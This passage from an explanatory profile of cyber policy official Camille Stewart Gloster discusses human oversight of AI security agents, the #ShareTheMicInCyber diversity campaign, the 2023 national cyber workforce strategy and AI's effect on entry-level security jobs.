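But writing a patch is only part of the work. Suppose a company takes five days to write one and its customers take another 30 days to install it. Cutting the five days to 45 minutes still leaves the customers exposed for 30 days, and an attacker with the same AI can use that time. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a podcast from the think tank CSIS, Carol Kuntz argues that powerful models are not enough without human oversight and a way to turn discoveries into fixes that people can deploy. Axios reports that Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term. He and Bulazel could both be right if defenders eventually gain more but take longer to put their gains to use.

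Stewart Gloster said in the interview that a cyber attack is sometimes not the best way for the United States to get the response it wants. By then, the administration had signaled that its coming strategy would include more offensive operations against adversaries who attack critical infrastructure. She replied that such operations were not new and that "there are a lot of tools in the toolkits." She did not list the alternatives, which in American practice include sanctions and criminal charges. After the strategy came out, GovCIO Media reported that an ONCD official had described it as a shift toward consequences for adversaries. Consequences can include sanctions, so this shift need not conflict with her advice.

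In June 2025, after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, she warned in her newsletter, *Command Line with Camille*, that Iran might retaliate with cyber attacks on water, power, food and emergency services. She gave two hypothetical scenarios to prepare for, an outage in a Georgia water system and ransomware at a New Mexico hospital.

On defense, she and the administration share at least one concern, that adopting AI can give adversaries more targets. Two days after the podcast came out, ONCD's Alexandra Seymour said the government wanted to adopt AI defenses quickly without adding such targets, CyberScoop reported. Stewart Gloster had already said that a company's new AI systems can become the most valuable thing to steal.

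### How much a person should approve

Stewart Gloster wants AI to recommend responses to an attack and people to stay involved in the decisions. AI should be "an augmentation to your team, not a replacement," she said on the podcast. Her main reason is that people know the context. An alert about a large download at midnight may mean theft or that the accounts department is closing its books.

Her other reason is ethical. Companies use software to look for employees who might steal data, and the software may give too much weight to one trait that past offenders happened to share. It could then flag innocent people and miss a thief who lacks the trait. She concludes that a company cannot do AI security well without doing AI ethics well. The example supports her, because the same error is unfair to employees and leaves the company less safe. But security and ethics can also conflict. Reading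 every employee's messages might catch more thieves, but it would seriously invade employees' privacy.

The usual objection to human approval is that it is too slow. If an intruder can copy a database in ten minutes, an approval that takes an hour comes too late. One of the magazine's experts wrote that "human-driven defense simply won't keep up", and another expected defenders to handle many incidents without a person in the loop. Axios reported that Mandia told an audience that AI agents would do both attack and defense within five years, with few people involved.

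People also get tired. An analyst who must review 600 actions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, without a break. If nearly all of them are harmless, the analyst will probably start approving them without checking, and the approval becomes a formality that lets the company blame a person when something goes wrong.

These objections apply most strongly to requiring a person to approve every action, which Stewart Gloster does not propose. Zeltser's *Articles on Artificial Intelligence* offers a framework for granting security agents authority over one kind of action at a time. A sensible dividing line is whether the company can easily undo the action. An agent could disconnect a suspicious laptop at once, because at worst an employee is annoyed and loses an hour. A person should decide whether to shut down a hospital's records system or delete data. Stewart Gloster told her host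 that "the ability to undo a mistake is huge", after he had promoted a Rubrik product that undoes mistakes.

She also described an organization that lets an agent approve requests for access to a tool or a building, but ends that access after 24 hours. The agent can recommend longer access, but a person has to grant it. The rule keeps routine work moving and prevents the forgotten permissions that caused the payroll leak. It does much less against a quick theft, since an intruder who persuades the agent to approve access still has a full day to copy files.

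## Her views on the cyber workforce, diversity and AI's effect on security jobs

Stewart Gloster advises keeping people involved in security decisions, which works only if employers can find and train them. She began working on that problem before joining the White House, with a social media campaign for Black security professionals.

### #ShareTheMicInCyber

In early June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the Instagram campaign #ShareTheMicNow highlighted Black women in entertainment. Stewart Gloster, then at Google, tweeted about doing something similar in cybersecurity and national security. Lauren Zabierek, who ran the Cyber Project at Harvard's Belfer Center, had the same idea and replied to the tweet. According to the Belfer Center's *#ShareTheMic in Cyber*, they recruited more than 40 pairs of people within weeks. On June 26, well-known security figures lent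 their Twitter and LinkedIn accounts to lesser-known Black practitioners, who posted about their careers and their experiences of racism.

The campaign gave practitioners an audience that might otherwise have taken years to build. In Harvard Gazette's *Hidden figures* (2021), Stewart Gloster said people in cybersecurity need a public profile to advance in their careers. She also described managers who say they sent a job opening to everyone they know, but if they know no people of color, the opening doesn't reach any.

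A second round that October drew more than 14 million Twitter impressions and almost 7,000 participants, according to the Belfer Center. An impression means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. Evidence of the campaign's effect on careers is anecdotal. SC Media's *#ShareTheMicInCyber founders amplify underrepresented voices* mentions one person who credited the campaign with an offer to become a board adviser. By May 2021 the campaign and its partner, Women in Security and Privacy, had raised more than $70,000 for scholarships and certifications, according to #ShareTheMicInCyber's *Share the Mic in Cyber Campaign Raises Over $70K in Grant Funding* (2021).

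In August 2022, the month Stewart Gloster started at the White House, the campaign became a fellowship at the think tank New America. New America reported early support from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Google, Schmidt Futures and the Hewlett Foundation. Fellows receive a stipend, do research and publish it. Almost 80 people applied for the first year, and New America chose seven, followed by seven more for 2024 and eight for 2025. New America's *Announcing the 2025 #ShareTheMicInCyber Fellows* (2025) describes one fellow's plan for a toolkit to translate legal requirements into terms that engineers can use. The fellows are mostly mid-career professionals, so the program may help people stay and advance in the field, but it brings in few beginners.

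### Diversity as a way to improve security

Stewart Gloster argues that a team with varied backgrounds does better security work. She made the case most fully in a 2020 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Systemic Racism Is a Cybersecurity Threat*. She wrote that disinformation spreads differently in immigrant communities, partly because many immigrants rely on encrypted services such as WhatsApp. Foreign governments also exploit real grievances about racism, and people who distrust institutions may ignore official warnings. She added that an attack on critical infrastructure does more harm in poor and minority communities, which tend to have weaker emergency services.

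Stewart Gloster told Fortune (2021) that understanding "cultural nuance" lets a team anticipate threats. Suppose criminals send Spanish-language WhatsApp messages that pretend to come from an immigration office and ask people to confirm their status through a link. A security team that watches only English-language email won't see them, but an employee whose relatives receive the messages might recognize the scam on the first day.

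In 2024 and again in 2025, she called a diverse workforce "the best proxy" for understanding people. But a person's background doesn't always show what they know. Some Hispanic employees never use WhatsApp, and an analyst from another background may have studied these scams for years. An employer that knows what knowledge it needs can test for it directly. Her argument is stronger when the employer doesn't know what it is missing, because a diverse team is more likely to include someone who notices.

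Background matters much less for other security work, such as finding a memory error in a program. In the Harvard interview she cited research linking diverse companies to better results, but this is limited evidence because successful companies may simply have more money to recruit widely. The essay also sometimes claims more than its evidence supports. For example, it calls low US investment in digital infrastructure in Africa and the Caribbean "at its core a race-based decision" without considering cost or commercial risk.

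Conservatives criticized the essay when she joined the White House. The Washington Free Beacon's *Biden's Cybersecurity Czar Says ‘Systemic Racism’ Is Major Threat to US Security* said she had portrayed the United States as an intrinsically racist society. She had put it differently in the Harvard interview, saying that tech founders built a culture around people like themselves, and "not intentionally". A reader can reject her view of the country and still accept that a team of similar people will overlook some threats.

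### What the workforce strategy proposed

At the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), she led the team that wrote the *National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy* (NCWES, 2023). In an August interview, The CyberWire's *White House releases cybersecurity workforce and education strategy* (2023), she said that the single page on the workforce in the National Cybersecurity Strategy would not have done the subject justice. Her team worked with 34 federal bodies and more than 200 organizations and experts. She tied the plan to secure design, saying that makers can't build secure products unless the people who plan, write and maintain them understand security, whatever their job titles.

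The strategy has four pillars. The first is basic cyber skills for every American, such as judging information online and using networks safely. The second is better cyber education, from schools to universities. The third covers the national workforce, including private employers, and the fourth covers federal government staff. The last two both include skills-based hiring, which means choosing people by the skills they can demonstrate.

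Under the first pillar, Dana, an imaginary warehouse worker in Ohio with a high school diploma, learns the basics in a free class at the library. Under the second, she takes a community college cybersecurity course that a local hospital helped design, and she starts each new topic once she has mastered the last. She also practices at a cyber clinic, where supervised students help small organizations find weaknesses in their systems.

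Under the third pillar, the hospital offers Dana a registered apprenticeship, a paid job with training that meets government standards. The hospital used to ask for a bachelor's degree but now asks applicants to investigate a simulated break-in. If she later wants a federal job, under the fourth pillar agencies would use similar tests, write job titles that describe the work, and share lists of qualified candidates so one application can reach several agencies.

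Dana needs private employers to change the most. A study cited in the strategy found that 46 percent of federal cybersecurity jobs were open to people without a bachelor's degree, compared with 20 percent in the private sector. ONCD could only encourage companies to open more jobs to these applicants. Stewart Gloster told The CyberWire that the federal government had "the smallest piece" of the work, and that companies, colleges, nonprofits and state and local governments were responsible for the rest.

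She therefore strongly emphasized local partnerships, which the strategy calls ecosystems. Employers in these partnerships tell colleges which skills they need, and colleges ask employers for placements. She wanted ONCD to bring partners together without becoming a bottleneck. The weakness of this approach is that partners are free to leave. If the hospital cuts its training budget, Dana finishes her course without an apprenticeship.

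In *Highlights from the National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology welcomed the strategy's local approach but pointed to practical limits. Seven states had reported shortages of computer science teachers. CyberCorps, a federal program that pays for students' education in return for government service, had produced only about 4,000 graduates in more than two decades.

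### Promises, job offers and missing data

The Office of the National Cyber Director published *Initial Stages of Implementation of the National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy* in June 2024, about eleven weeks after Stewart Gloster left. Its largest numbers are only promises by more than 100 organizations, which included investing $95 million, hiring 13,000 people and training one million. The numbers are also imprecise, because one of the report's examples is worth more than $100 million by itself.

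The figures for hiring are far smaller. A federal recruitment drive called Tech to Gov had led to 150 tentative job offers. In her 2020 essay, Stewart Gloster had praised a single DHS career fair that produced 150 offers. The Tech to Gov offers also went to experienced professionals, so they are weak evidence that the government had become more open to hiring people like Dana. The Department of Veterans Affairs created an apprenticeship for newcomers, but expected only about five veterans in its first group.

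Some changes could matter more over time. In April 2024 the administration announced that it would move its main IT job category, which covers nearly 100,000 federal employees, to skills-based hiring. Private donors had put more than $25 million into cyber clinics, enough to open them at 45 more institutions. The average investigation for a top secret clearance had fallen from 411 days to 155, though that came from a broader reform. ONCD planned its first full report on results for fall 2025, but the administration had changed by then.

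Stewart Gloster had said from the start that poor data would make progress hard to measure. In Nextgov/FCW's *White House cyber office has its eye on workforce data*, she said that people disagreed about who counts as a cyber worker and that the definition kept changing. For example, a hospital lawyer who spends half the week on data breaches might count in one survey and not in another. Mark Montgomery, who directs a group that continues the work of a congressional cyber commission, called the government's figures "inconsistent, bordering on irrelevant."

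The same gap affects her case for diversity. The strategy reports that women hold 26 percent of cyber jobs, though they make up 49 percent of all workers. For Black and Hispanic workers, it relies on figures for technology jobs in general. ONCD considered a national center for cyber data, and Stewart Gloster held a meeting on which figures to collect and who should own them. A month after leaving, she still called measurement "a really hard problem" in Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber workforce efforts need to address diversity ‘head on’* (2024).

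### How large is the shortage, and who gets the jobs?

The strategy's urgency is based on estimates of unfilled jobs, which vary widely. Stewart Gloster put the number at 500,000 in 2021, and the strategy cited an estimate of 411,000 for 2022. The job-tracking site CyberSeek counted more than 663,000 openings from May 2022 through April 2023, according to *White House releases strategy to expand the U.S. cyber workforce*.

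Counting job openings over a year can make a shortage look larger than it is. Suppose ten companies each lose an analyst to one of the others. Ten advertisements appear, but every company can be fully staffed a month later without hiring a newcomer. Other openings may be real but out of reach for beginners because they require ten years' experience. Better data would distinguish these cases, so she has good reason to be interested in the subject, but her office cited the big numbers before it had the data to interpret them.

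Dropping the degree requirement also does little for Dana if the employer still wants three years of experience. Under federal purchasing rules, agencies were already not supposed to set minimum education or experience requirements for contractors' staff when buying IT services, yet in 2024 ONCD was still trying to get agencies to follow those rules more widely. Apprenticeships are a better answer because beginners gain experience while earning a wage, though they cost employers more than rewriting a job advertisement.

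Stewart Gloster supports skills-based hiring, but she told Nextgov/FCW that it could "fall short" if employers don't go into inner-city schools and rural communities. Critics of diversity programs want employers to select on merit alone, and skills-based hiring goes a long way toward meeting that demand. Recruiting in more places changes who hears about a hiring test, but every applicant still takes the same test with the same pass mark.

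The objection has more force when a program reserves money for one group. Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave $25,000 toward the training costs of Black practitioners, according to Women in Security and Privacy's *Announcing Craig Newmark Philanthropies Grant Support of WISP #ShareTheMicInCyber Campaign*. A white applicant with the same income and ability could not have used it. Supporters can defend this preference as a small private gift to people the industry had long overlooked, but it is still a preference.

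In the Harvard interview, Stewart Gloster said that people who feared losing out had a "scarcity mentality", and that this made no sense in a field with 500,000 unfilled jobs. Her reply is fair if beginners can fill those jobs. It is weaker for a single senior post, where hiring one candidate means rejecting the others, and weaker still if the shortage is mainly of experienced staff.

### After the change of administration

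On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programs and froze most civilian hiring, with an exception for national security posts. CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. For someone like Dana, this meant fewer federal openings and more competition from experienced people who had just left the government.

Skills-based hiring fared better. In its May 2025 Merit Hiring Plan, the federal personnel office told agencies to test candidates' skills, drop unnecessary degree requirements, and stop using statistics on race and sex in recruitment and hiring. The new administration thus kept the method Stewart Gloster had promoted but rejected her purpose for it. The #ShareTheMicInCyber fellowship did not depend on federal policy in the same way, and New America had announced its 2025 fellows six days before Trump took office.

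On the Data Security Decoded podcast in February 2026, Stewart Gloster was pleased to hear that the coming cyber strategy would mention the workforce. She supported vocational training but asked, "Where's the money for all of this?" She also wanted to know whether the plan would reach beyond federal employees. Funding for training may not be enough. Data & Society's *(404) Job Not Found* (2026), a study of Black workers in Atlanta, examines problems that training cannot fix and calls for completely rethinking workforce development.

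### AI and the first job in security

Stewart Gloster's view is that AI should support security staff, not replace them. This is advice on how to run a team, and it doesn't predict how many people companies will hire. Suppose ten junior analysts each check 100 alerts a day, and an AI system starts to handle 800 of the 1,000. The remaining 200 alerts need only two analysts. The AI supports those two, as she recommends, but the company can leave the other eight posts empty as people move on. It would need more than two analysts only if it gave them other work, such as investigating threats it used to ignore.

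In a survey reported in HRD's *Don't kill your security talent pipeline in the age of AI*, 52 percent of security professionals said AI would reduce the need for entry-level staff at least somewhat. The figure appears to come from a July 2025 survey by ISC2, a professional association that certifies security workers. Expel, a security company, cites that survey in *Will AI replace cybersecurity professionals?* The survey measured expectations, so it doesn't show whether employers have cut junior jobs.

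There are also signs of an actual decline in entry-level postings. An article from the RSA Conference, a large security event, cites a report that they fell severely across technology and security. The article attributes this to AI systems that sort alerts and read logs, tasks that used to go to beginners. AI is a plausible cause, but tight budgets and an influx of experienced applicants would also reduce junior postings, and a fall across both fields doesn't show how much of it happened in security.

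The same article cites ISC2 research in which 59 percent of security teams reported serious skills gaps. Employers can be short of skilled people and still turn beginners away. In that case the headline shortage is a poor guide for Dana, because training more beginners won't fill a senior post this year.

A junior hired now could fill a senior job in several years, and that is the main argument for continuing to hire juniors. Expel notes that sorting alerts used to be the training ground for new analysts. Security Magazine published a similar warning that people develop judgment by repeatedly working through messy problems, and that AI can shorten only part of that process. *The First-Rung Problem* (2026), a policy brief on all fields exposed to AI, predicts a possible shortage of experienced staff within a decade if employers stop hiring juniors. Such a shortage could make Stewart Gloster's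 own advice harder to follow, because she wants people who know the context to check what AI recommends, and most of them would have learned that context in junior jobs.

AI might also help beginners learn. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a New America article by the fellowship she co-founded, suggests that an AI assistant could create personalized exercises, such as a simulated attack on an industrial plant. As evidence that this would work, it says that AI coding assistants made less experienced engineers 2.5 times as efficient. But working faster with an assistant doesn't prove that someone has learned to notice when the assistant is wrong.

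In July 2026, ISC2's *Why This Is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform* predicted that entry-level jobs would change rather than disappear, with beginners supervising AI models, checking their output and running simulations. That fits Stewart Gloster's view of AI, but the article accepts that total headcount may fall and that the new jobs will demand more of beginners. It calls for structured apprenticeships. ISC2 sells training, so it has some interest in recommending them.

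Apprenticeships were already part of the NCWES, but AI makes it harder to decide who should pay for them. If the hospital spends two years teaching Dana to supervise an AI system, a bank can hire her away with a higher salary. The hospital may prefer to let AI do the beginner's work and recruit someone trained elsewhere. Public money can make employers more willing to train beginners. In 2023 the Labor Department awarded about $108 million to expand apprenticeships, but that sum had to cover many industries besides cybersecurity.
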